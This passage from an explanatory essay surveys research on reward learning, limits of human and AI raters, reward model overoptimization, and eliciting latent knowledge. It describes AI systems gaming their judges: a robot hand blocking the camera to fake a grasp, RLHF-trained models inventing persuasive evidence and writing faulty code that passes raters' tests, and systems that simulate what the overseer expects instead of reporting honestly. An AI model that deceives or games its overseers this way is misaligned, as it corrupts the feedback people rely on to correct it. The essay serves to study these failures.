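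Reward cannot promote a behavior that the system never tries, because the gradient is zero when p_i = 0. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts what a language model can already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that such training changed models' internal features gradually and only a little, mainly in late layers and in features related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the gain from training. Other researchers think that longer training does add new abilities. The gradualist argument depends on changes being small, but small changes could also leave a tendency to hide faults largely intact wherever the judge doesn't notice it.

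### What feedback leaves undetermined

Collecting more feedback from the same judge would not distinguish A from B. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much a learner could infer about a reward function from unlimited data. If two reward functions would produce exactly the same data, the learner cannot determine which is right, however much data it has. They call the reward function partially identifiable in such cases. This is a problem only if the two functions would give different results when the learner uses them.

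Changing a reward often doesn't change which behavior is best. For example, if a robot gets an extra point for every stair it climbs and loses a point for every stair it descends, all routes between the same two floors gain or lose the same total, so the best route stays the same. The general form of this adjustment, called potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ discounts later rewards. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behavior in a known environment identifies a reward function up to an adjustment of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards for things that never happen can also vary freely, which is a concern if a system might later make them happen.

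Human comparisons can reveal more about a reward than expert behavior can. In a common model, raters choose the better of two behaviors more reliably when the difference in value is larger, and choose at random when the values are equal. Skalse and colleagues show that, under this model, unlimited comparisons of short pieces of behavior identify the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. Perfect raters would reveal less, because the rate of mistakes shows how large the differences in value are.

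The same assumption causes trouble when a rater cannot see the difference between A and B. The rater will choose each about half the time, and under the model this means they have equal value. The inferred reward function then doesn't penalize hidden faults, even though the rater may care about them a great deal. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on raters making mistakes in the way the model assumes, and that real people probably don't quite do so.

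They also prove that anything computed from ambiguous data inherits the ambiguity. If ratings don't distinguish A from B, neither a reward model trained on them nor a policy trained on that reward model can recover the difference from those ratings. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as pretraining or another judge.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes geometrically how other sources of feedback can help. Each comparison rules out some reward functions by requiring w·ΔΦ ≥ 0, where w lists the weights on the features and ΔΦ is the difference in features between the preferred behavior and the rejected one. If A and B have the same recorded features, ΔΦ is zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which every reward function satisfies, so even a million such comparisons would rule out nothing. Running the program on unusual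 inputs might make the hidden fault visible, so that the next comparison rules something out. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of feedback reduces the ambiguity if each reveals something the other misses.

A reward function that fits its training environment perfectly may still fail elsewhere. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. One reward function assigns 1 to both results, and another assigns 0 to the first and 2 to the second. Both give the action an average value of 1, so feedback that depends only on the average cannot distinguish them. If the second result later becomes certain, the action is worth 1 under one function and 2 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of feedback, the inferred values of actions whose results have changed could be anything. The theorem requires that rewards can depend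 on an action's result as well as on the action, and it describes the worst case. But new abilities often change the results of a system's actions, so the worst case is relevant to a system that keeps learning.

### Why beliefs are easier to correct

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be deadly, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that a system needs a judge to correct its values but not its beliefs. When a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". A system does not get this correction when its values produce good behavior in the tested cases and bad behavior elsewhere. If beliefs also depended on a judge, the system's concepts might stop advancing at about the point where the judge stopped being useful.

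Suppose that 60% of programs with a hidden fault fail within a year, but the system predicts that only 10% will. Predictive training penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average penalty is 1.42 if the system predicts 10% and 0.67 if it predicts 60%, so training on records of old programs will push the forecast toward 60%. Nobody has to decide whether hidden faults are bad, or even know that they exist. The system may well develop a concept that distinguishes repairs from cover-ups because the concept improves its predictions, even though the judge still gives both a score of 1.

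The system's concepts can therefore improve without any improvement in the feedback on its values. Yudkowsky adds that factual questions have close to a single answer, whereas many different goals are internally consistent, so learning more about the world doesn't by itself favor the right goal. He concludes that capabilities will generalize further than alignment. His main historical evidence is human evolution, which selected strictly for reproduction and produced people who invented contraception. This is one case, and developers, unlike evolution, can inspect what they produce and revise the selection rule. Yudkowsky expects the reply that gradient descent is different but gives it little weight, because he thinks evolution is the only process we have observed producing general intelligence.

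The contrast is real but less sharp than it sounds. The records that correct the system's forecast could also help the judge. If the company waited a year and scored repairs by whether the programs failed, A would score higher than B. This would be slow, and somebody would have to trace each failure to the repair and decide that it mattered, but the information exists. Some hidden differences leave no trace in any data, so predictive training won't correct beliefs about them either.

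Text also contains a lot of information about what people want. A model that predicts programmers' complaints will probably learn that they hate hidden faults, so its concept of a good repair can improve even if no one judges its repairs. But a system can have that concept without acting on it, just as a successful fraudster has to understand honesty well but still deceives people. Something still has to connect the system's behavior to the concept, as reward does in Turner's story.

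### Why feedback can reach cases nobody can judge

So far, each behavior has had its own adjustable number, and changing one has affected the others only because probabilities must add up to 1. In a neural network, however, the same weights produce behavior in many situations, so feedback on simple repairs, which the judge can check thoroughly, also changes how the system handles complicated ones. The best gradualist reply to the arguments above is therefore that the judge doesn't have to see every hidden fault if catching the visible ones makes the system more honest in general.

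A small example shows how much this might matter. Suppose the log-odds of a real repair over a cover-up are a + u for simple programs and a + v for complicated ones, where a is a shared tendency and u and v are specific to each kind of program. The judge can score only the simple programs correctly. Since a and u affect those scores equally, gradient steps change them by equal amounts. If training raises the log-odds on simple programs from 0 to 4, the share of real repairs there rises from 50% to 98%. Half of the increase in log-odds is in a, so the log-odds on complicated programs rise by 2. If real repairs and cover-ups there started at 0.30 to 0.50, the ratio of A to B in the earlier example, the share of real repairs rises from 37.5% to about 82%, even though the judge never gave a useful score on a complicated program.

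The outcome depends on what the network uses for both simple and complicated repairs. If they share nothing, complicated repairs would not improve. The shared part could also be a tendency such as "make the program look fixed". On simple programs, the network can only do this by fixing the fault, but on complicated ones it can hide the fault instead. Training would then strengthen the wrong tendency even though every score was correct. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known example in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin.

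A trait can also spread just because it tends to accompany rewarded behavior. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection. If a trait can be measured from the system's outputs, its average level changes by Cov(ω, s), where s is how strongly an output shows the trait and ω is the factor by which training has changed that output's probability. If honest summaries usually accompany good repairs, rewarding good repairs will make honest summaries more common even if nobody scores honesty. The equation also explains why A rises slightly, from 0.30 to 0.37, under the judge who cannot tell A from B. A is overrepresented among the repairs that score well until C has almost disappeared.

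Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model learning arithmetic. The prompts included right and wrong hints, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The equation closely matched how the influence of wrong hints changed during training. The equation does not establish whether an unrewarded trait will be good, because that depends on which traits happen to occur together.

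OpenAI has found some large and welcome effects of this general kind. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models on identical data for 95% of the computing budget. For the remaining 5%, one model continued with standard training, while the other had conversations about health and was rewarded for beneficial behavior. The second model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including measures of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. In a broader experiment, the researchers rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction across twelve domains. The resulting model beat its comparison model on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did better by a statistically significant margin on 30 evaluations and significantly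 worse on three.

These results are good evidence that reward in one area can improve behavior in others. The same networks can also spread bad lessons. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that had learned to write insecure code later gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. A judge who rewards cover-ups in software might therefore encourage dishonesty elsewhere. More varied training does not necessarily prevent this. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, greater variety makes a system more likely to learn to reason about what earns reward, because that strategy works on every task.

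A model can also improve on the cases its judge checks while getting much worse on others. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) built a model that could answer as either of two characters, Alice or Bob, and gave each character its own version of the same questions. When they rewarded correct answers on Bob's version, accuracy rose there and fell to 0% on Alice's. It fell because the model had almost stopped acting as Alice, not because it had lost the ability to answer. The researchers set up this split deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often similar failures happen in ordinary training. It does show that shared weights and correct rewards are not enough to ensure good generalization.

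Whether feedback can correctly guide a system's values in cases the judge doesn't understand therefore depends on how that particular system generalizes. OpenAI's evaluations cannot settle this for the hardest cases, because scoring them requires someone who knows what good behavior looks like. One way around this problem is to train a system on a weak judge's labels and save the correct answers for the final test.

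## Where human raters and reward models stop telling good from bad

The judges' blind spots in the software example were chosen to make the arithmetic work. Real raters have blind spots for various reasons, and what could fix a blind spot depends on its cause.

In an early case, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people rated videos of a simulated robot hand, and their ratings were meant to train it to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The raters saw the scene from only one angle, so they could not tell whether the hand held anything, as the blog post *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

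These raters lacked information. They knew what grasping was and would have noticed the trick if they had seen it from the side. A rater can also have all the information but lack the skill to use it, like someone who reads every line of an attempted proof and cannot tell whether it is valid. Or the rater may lack a concept. Someone who has never heard of isotopes won't wonder whether a diamond contains carbon-14 or ask for an instrument that could detect it.

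A second camera can supply missing information, and time or training can supply missing skill. A missing concept is harder to fix because the rater doesn't know that anything is missing. We may therefore learn little about one of these shortfalls by experimenting on another.

### Scoring what the rater believes happened

Ordinary reward learning treats a rating as a response to what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) treats it as a response to what the rater believes the system did. If a rater praises the hand in front of the ball because they believe it is grasping the ball, the praise is evidence that they like grasping. A developer who knows what the rater believed can then reward actual grasping.

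Their model describes behavior in the rater's own features, which are high-level properties such as "the ball was grasped". For each course of behavior ξ, the list λ(ξ) gives the true strength of every feature. Lang and Forré call λ the rater's ontology, although the rater may be unable to work out these strengths. The rater cares about each feature ω to a degree R(ω), so the true value of the behavior is

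G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) · R(ω)

The rater, however, receives only an observation o, such as a video, and forms a belief ε_ω(o) about the strength of each feature. The score depends on those beliefs:

score(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) · R(ω)

The same weights R appear in both equations, so a developer who knows both ε and λ can infer from the scores what a rater cares about, even when the rater is wrong about what happened.

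Suppose a robot carries crates across a warehouse, and a rater scores clips of it on two features, success (the crate arrives) and damage to the contents. The rater's weights are +1 for success and −2 for damage, but the developer doesn't know this. In one clip, the crate arrives with its contents broken, but the camera shows only the outside. The rater therefore believes that success is 1 and damage is 0, and gives a score of +1. The developer can conclude that success has a weight of 1. But the weight of damage is multiplied by zero, so it could be anything, and more clips of closed crates won't narrow it down.

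Then the rater sees a clip in which a crate falls and bursts open. Success is 0, damage is 1, and the score is −2, so damage must have a weight of −2. The developer can now return to the first clip, in which both features were really present, and calculate 1 − 2 = −1. The table also includes a clip in which nothing went wrong.

| Clip | What happened (success, damage) | What the rater believed | Score given | Corrected score |
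|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate arrives, contents intact | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Crate arrives, contents broken inside | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Crate falls and bursts open | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −2 | −2 |

Collecting the third clip is not enough if the developer ignores the rater's beliefs. If the developer fits the two weights by least squares to what actually happened in the three clips, they come out at about 1.67 for success and −1.33 for damage. The crate with broken contents would then score +0.33, so training would still favor delivering it over doing nothing.

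The correction requires some person or system to know that the contents were broken and that the rater missed it. That is a lot to know, but it is factual, and the rater still judges how bad damage is. If beliefs are easier to correct than values, as Yudkowsky argues, then separating the facts from the value judgment is attractive. A system with a better world model than the rater's could supply the facts.

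### What a substitute model of the rater guarantees

Lang and Forré work out exactly what the scores leave open. Let E turn a set of weights into the rater's scores, and let Λ turn the same weights into the true value of every behavior. Two sets of weights fit the scores equally well if E gives the same result for both. The remaining ambiguity is therefore

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

where ker E contains every change to the weights that leaves all scores the same, and V contains the weights that the developer considers possible. With only the closed crates, ker E contains every change to the weight of damage, so the value of a behavior could be off by any multiple of the damage it causes. In a similar example from the paper, a rater never notices a vulnerability in some code. One reward function that fits all of this rater's feedback gives extra reward for vulnerabilities.

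Lang and Forré call the model complete when the ambiguity is zero. One sufficient condition is that every behavior's true list of features is a weighted sum of lists the rater has believed at some point. In the warehouse, (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rater can be wrong about many clips as long as every feature that matters appears in the rater's beliefs in enough combinations to separate it from the others.

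Prior knowledge can also help determine the weights. If the developer already knew that the rater minds damage twice as much as they value success, the first clip would have been enough to set both.

In practice, a developer cannot write down a rater's features, let alone the rater's beliefs about them, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute model is good enough. A substitute covers the true model if, for every set of weights in the true model, some set in the substitute produces the same scores and the same true values. They prove that if a substitute covers the true model and is also complete, any of its weights that reproduce the rater's scores give the correct value for every behavior, even if the developer doesn't know the rater's real features.

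But the guarantee depends on completeness, and a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. So if the rater never perceives damage, no model that covers the rater's model can recover how much the damage matters.

Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a large neural network as a substitute list of features. Concepts often correspond to directions in this activity, so a linear translation from it to the rater's features might exist. One version of the network would read the full behavior, and another would imitate the rater's understanding of the video. The second might be prompted to think like a typical evaluator, or it might be an earlier, less capable version of the network. The developer would fit weights to the rater's scores using the imitating version's activity, then apply the same weights to the activity of the version that reads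 the full behavior.

The paper is theoretical and does not test this. Lang and Forré call the imitation the most speculative part, because a network might predict a rater's answers while its internal activity still reflects what the network has learned. The theory also assumes that values add up linearly across features and that raters can give exact scores. If raters only choose between pairs of clips, their choices determine the scores only up to an unknown constant, and with a real network this constant could distort the inferred values.

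### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well raters judge a model's outputs as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proceeds. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to check the results.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write and run their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions per task and compared each model before and after training.

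The study used two reward models to train on the passage questions. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had written 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Human approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
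|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on questions with two possible answers is worse than guessing at random. Raters who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not getting careless. But the model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the raters wrote. On the passages, the trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less.

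The time limits made the task hard. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. But raters elsewhere work at a similar pace. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), 475 people checking examples without assistance averaged about 25 ratings an hour, or less than two and a half minutes per rating.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and raises a more serious objection about the training. On the passage task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could not tell which answer was correct and could respond only to how the argument sounded. The model in training saw a passage cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, which gave it little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn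 to be persuasive. On the programming task, the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the passage experiments with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. They did not repeat the human study, the other passage experiment or the programming experiment. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that the original study shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

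The criticism seems right. The passage experiment is weak evidence about how often normal training misleads people, but fairly good evidence about what happens when a judge lacks information, because the reward model had almost none of it. The repeat also suggests that missing information can be restored, although the repeat changed several things at once. The programming experiment is closer to a test of missing skill, because those raters could see the whole program and run it but didn't think of the inputs on which it would fail.

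### Raters at the edge of their expertise

People can judge AI systems' work well when they know the subject. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that human graders were 90.4% accurate on the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of AI-written proofs. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a second human grader gave students' solutions exactly the same mark as the original expert 82% of the time and never disagreed severely. In both cases, the graders could do the mathematics themselves and had fairly clear standards for what counts as an error.

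Agreement drops when the standard is less clear. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists evaluated the individual points in reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Pairs of experts reached an agreement score of only 0.44 on how significant a point was, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These experts had the relevant training, but they seem to have disagreed about how much a flaw matters, which more information or time would not settle.

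In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts and non-experts rated AI agents' analyses of lung cancer data. The two expert ratings of an analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of agent. A standard measure of agreement on overall quality was slightly below zero for the experts and 0.11 for the non-experts. The study was small and exploratory, and the low agreement would be partly expected if the analyses were all about equally good. Still, these scores would have given a policy gradient very little signal. Averaging over more raters reduces random error, but that helps only if the raters share an underlying judgment.

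In *But it sounded confident* (2026), lay users generally recognized accurate medical advice from a chatbot and often recognized inaccurate advice, but they missed some errors, especially when the condition was ambiguous or did not seem dangerous. This is a problem for training that relies on such judgments, because a careful judge would be most useful when a condition wrongly seems harmless.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) offers an explanation. A novice might judge a response by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it assesses urgency correctly, separates established from contested treatments, and is no more confident than the evidence allows. The chatbot study only partly supports this, because the chatbot's tone made little difference. People thought it sounded confident whatever wording it used. But the study and the explanation are consistent if lay raters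 mostly don't check what clinicians check. In Lang and Forré's terms, "wrong about urgency" would then rarely enter the raters' beliefs, and hiring more lay raters would not change that.

Specialists have a version of the same problem, because expertise gets narrower as tasks get harder. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking them only to rule out answers in their own field. A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be sure that it is not a heart condition. Such exclusions are reliable but carry little information. If four answers are equally likely, learning the right one provides 2 bits of information, while ruling one out provides about 0.4. The method also needs a list of possible answers and specialists whose fields cover the wrong ones. It can make up for missing skill by combining what different people know, but it cannot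 supply a concept that is outside everyone's field.

### How reward models add errors of their own

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that are easy to run together: R*, which is what the developer really wants; R_human, the score that a rater would give; and R_train, the score that training uses. The total error has two parts:

R* − R_train = (R* − R_human) + (R_human − R_train)

The first difference is the raters' error, and the second is the reward model's error in predicting the raters' judgments. Developers usually train a reward model on responses from an early version of the system, then leave it unchanged while the system learns. As the system's responses become less like those early ones, the reward model predicts the raters' judgments less accurately because it is scoring responses unlike any in its training data.

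Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of people, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 100,000 pairs of responses that the gold model had labeled. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

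The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. When the method was to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d).

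With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = 2, where the gold score is 1, and returns to zero at d = 4. Picking from n responses gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the gold score would peak when picking from about 150 responses. Picking from about 24 million would give a response no better, on average, than one chosen at random, although its proxy score would be far higher.

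Random error cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so only a share of the apparent gain is real. That share is Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)), or half if the two variances are equal, but the true score never falls. Since the gold score did fall, the proxies must have had errors that heavy optimization selects for, like the error of the rater who judges by sparkle and so prefers moissanite.

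Larger proxies and more data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Penalizing divergence from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance from that policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. In those methods, correcting for a known bias toward long answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

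One finding mildly supports the gradualist argument. Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to exploit a proxy faster, but when they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, the gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, and the gaps between proxy and gold scores were almost the same. However, the larger policy was at most about the size of the gold model, so this does not show what happens when a system knows much more than its judge.

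### What fresh comparisons can and cannot repair

The obvious remedy is for the developer to collect new ratings of the system's current behavior after each round of training and use them to train a new reward model. This is the most practical form of the gradualist argument, in which the reward model stays only one small step behind the system.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF, in which reward models are retrained as new ratings are collected. A policy with 410 million weights trained against much smaller reward models, and a reward model with 7 billion weights supplied the ratings in place of people. In the first round, the policy's scores on the larger model fell sharply, to below zero, once it had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, with all the accumulated ratings in the training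 data, the scores stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth.

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. The most reliable method restarted each round from the original policy, using the improved reward model. When a round continued from the previous round's policy, early over-optimization was hard to undo. The average gold score under this method did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because the policy's outputs had become too uniform for much exploration. Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies led to steady improvement but did not fix the worst cases.

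This is a problem for the gradualist argument, which relies on later feedback to correct earlier mistakes as the same system continues training. In this experiment, the system often failed to recover even after it received better feedback. The models were very small, and the mixed method did better with larger reward models, so the problem may shrink with scale. But developers who want these corrections to work should probably keep earlier versions of a system and be willing to return to them.

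More data also has diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much M comparisons can improve a system that may move a divergence of at most K from its starting policy. In their model, the gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which multiplies the achievable gain by √2, an increase of about 41%. Moving further from the starting policy without more comparisons does not help, and risks over-optimization. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in results in tests with a 70-billion-weight gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons.

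All three experiments use a gold model both to stand in for the raters and to define the truth, so R* and R_human are identical and the raters' error is zero. The results therefore concern only the second part of the error, the reward model's failure to predict its raters on new behavior. The reward model lacks information about what the raters would say, and fresh comparisons supply it. Aouad and colleagues also added random noise to the labels, but the raters were still right on average.

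Now suppose the raters themselves see only closed crates. Fresh comparisons will show them crates with new kinds of broken contents, and they will approve those too. Retraining might even make things worse. An early reward model trained to give low scores to visible damage could, by luck, also give low scores to hidden damage, if something in the data revealed it. Because the raters approve crates with hidden damage, retraining on their fresh ratings would raise those scores. The new reward model would predict the raters better but be a worse guide to what they want.

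### Automatic judges on unfamiliar work

AI judges can fail in much the same way outside familiar material. When *RealMath-Eval* asked leading models to grade the students' solutions, none matched the expert's mark more than 38% of the time, compared with 82% for the second human. Every model made severe errors on at least 26% of the solutions. The models were strong at mathematics and had the correct solution and the same grading rules as the people, but they misjudged how serious a student's particular mistake was, and at least one tended to accept work that was roughly correct. Skill at solving problems therefore does not guarantee skill at grading other people's attempts. Newer models have since replaced those in the test, which included GPT-5.2, so the numbers may have improved.

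Developers could try to catch such errors by checking whether several AI judges agree, but three AI judges who agree provide much less evidence than three independent people would. In the study of scientific reviews, pairs of AI judges reached agreement scores of 0.83 to 0.88 on the significance of a point, while their agreement with human experts was only 0.43 to 0.55. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* suggests that the AI judges share a standard that differs from the human one. This does not make them bad judges, since they agreed with humans about as well as humans agreed with each other.

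### Concepts that no rater has

None of these experiments clearly tests what happens when a rater or reward model lacks a concept. The gold-model experiments vary how much a reward model has learned about its raters, and Wen and colleagues gave people too little time and, in one task, gave the reward model too little text. The medical studies come closest, because clinicians use distinctions that lay people may not have. But a lay rater who misses an error about urgency may understand urgency and misjudge it in that case. To tell a missing concept from a misjudgment, researchers could teach the relevant distinction to half of the raters and see whether their ratings changed.

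Even that experiment would use a concept that some people already have. If an AI system develops a concept that nobody has, no expert can supply the correct answers.

Under Lang and Forré's model, many such cases seem less serious than they sound, because the model represents behavior in terms of the rater's features, whatever concepts the system uses. A person who has never heard of isotopes still cares about getting sick. If carbon-14 harms people who wear the diamonds, the rater can learn of the harm once somebody shows them the consequences, and the weight they give to harm then applies. The rater therefore needs information about consequences rather than the concept of an isotope, and a longer trial or a well-informed assistant might provide it.

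This works only if the new concept matters because of something the rater already cares about. The Arbital article's question about how much chimpanzees matter, once we know that minds are made of parts, does not meet this condition. Lang and Forré assume that the rater already has a fixed weight for every relevant feature, and that feedback only has to reveal it. Someone who has just learned about a new kind of mind may not have a weight for it yet, and their ratings cannot reveal one until they have thought about it and formed one.

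## Whether a system learns the intended concept or the judge's opinion

If a judge makes no mistakes during training, a system that does what is good earns the same scores as one that does what the judge will rate as good. The two behave differently only later, in a case the judge would get wrong. A system can therefore learn to value the judge's opinion instead of the intended concept even when all its feedback was correct, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which it learned.

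Neural networks sometimes learn a stand-in for the concept their trainers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognize which hospital had taken each picture. That stand-in stops working when the pictures come from a new hospital. The judge's opinion is a much more durable stand-in, because the scores record that opinion and so matching it never lowers the score.

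### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes this problem, which researchers now call ELK. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system controls the doors and other machinery, and the owner watches the diamond through a camera. The system can predict what the camera will show under any plan, and the owner approves plans that end with the diamond in view.

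A thief might take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera, so that the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the system probably has to represent the photograph, and it may represent the theft too. This knowledge is latent, meaning it is inside the system but the owner cannot see it. The owner wants to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on this knowledge.

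Developers could try to train the system to answer such questions by collecting cases in which people are sure what happened and rewarding correct answers. Christiano and his co-authors describe two ways a system could get all of these right. A direct translator reports what the system believes about the diamond. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers are identical in the training cases because people's conclusions there are correct. But if the diamond has been stolen and a photograph of it is in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

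Developers could stage some thefts themselves, using the same photograph trick, and reward the system for answering that the diamond is gone. A system that simulates a naive viewer would then lose reward, but one that simulates a viewer who knows about the photograph trick would not. The second system would still give a false answer when a thief used a trick that nobody had thought to stage.

Training might favor the direct translator if it is simpler. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions first. A direct translator only has to look up a belief that the system already has, whereas a human simulator needs a model of a person. But a language model has learned from so much human writing that it probably has a good model of people already. And as a system's concepts move away from ours, translating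 them into our terms takes more work, while simulating a person takes about as much as before. Simulation is therefore easiest, compared with translation, in the systems whose honest reports we would need most.

### What counts as an honest answer

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish honesty from truthfulness. Their example is a soccer referee relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats this, the call is honest but not true, because honesty depends on what the referee believes.

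To make this exact, let Y be whatever the question is about and x be everything the system observes. Let Pr_A be the probabilities in the system's own model of the world. An answer y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | x) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | x)

for every other possible answer y′. In other words, the system gives its best guess.

This definition works only if the system's world model contains Y. If the model contains no diamonds, Pr_A assigns no probability to "the diamond is in the vault", and the definition doesn't identify any answer as honest. De Blanc's utility function failed in the same way when atoms disappeared from his agent's ontology. The direct translator therefore needs something like de Blanc's map φ, which takes states described in the new concepts to states described in the old ones.

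Choosing that map can require deciding what the question means. Suppose some process in the vault slowly replaces the diamond's ordinary carbon with carbon-14. The system might know exactly which atoms are where and still have no settled answer to whether the diamond is there, because one reasonable translation gives "yes" and another gives "no". A system that always chose the translation its owner would find reassuring could mislead the owner badly without holding or reporting any false belief about the atoms.

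Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the developers and the system share the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. They acknowledge that ELK may be hard even to define without this assumption. Their main result is negative even for this easier problem, in which nobody's concepts have changed.

### Why perfect feedback does not guarantee honesty

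Friedl and colleagues represent a training environment as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with extra nodes for the system's answer and its score. In one example, a system reads a weather report that gives temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same report. Neither has a measurement of sunshine, so no arrow can run directly from sunshine to the score.

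The system may still infer more about the sunshine from the report than its developers can. Similarly, suppose a drone sends its owner both a camera feed and the raw data from a laser scanner. The owner has all the data but cannot read the scans, so the system may be able to locate objects much more accurately than the owner can.

If the judge always knew the truth, rewarding true answers would be enough to encourage honesty. For example, a referee who earns a point for every call that a perfect video review confirms does best by always calling what they think most likely happened. The problem arises when the judge can be wrong.

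The impossibility theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes in any training situation but would make one in some possible situation outside training. It also assumes that the training procedure may produce any system that earns the best possible score. Under these assumptions, the procedure may produce a system that simulates the judge instead of an honest one.

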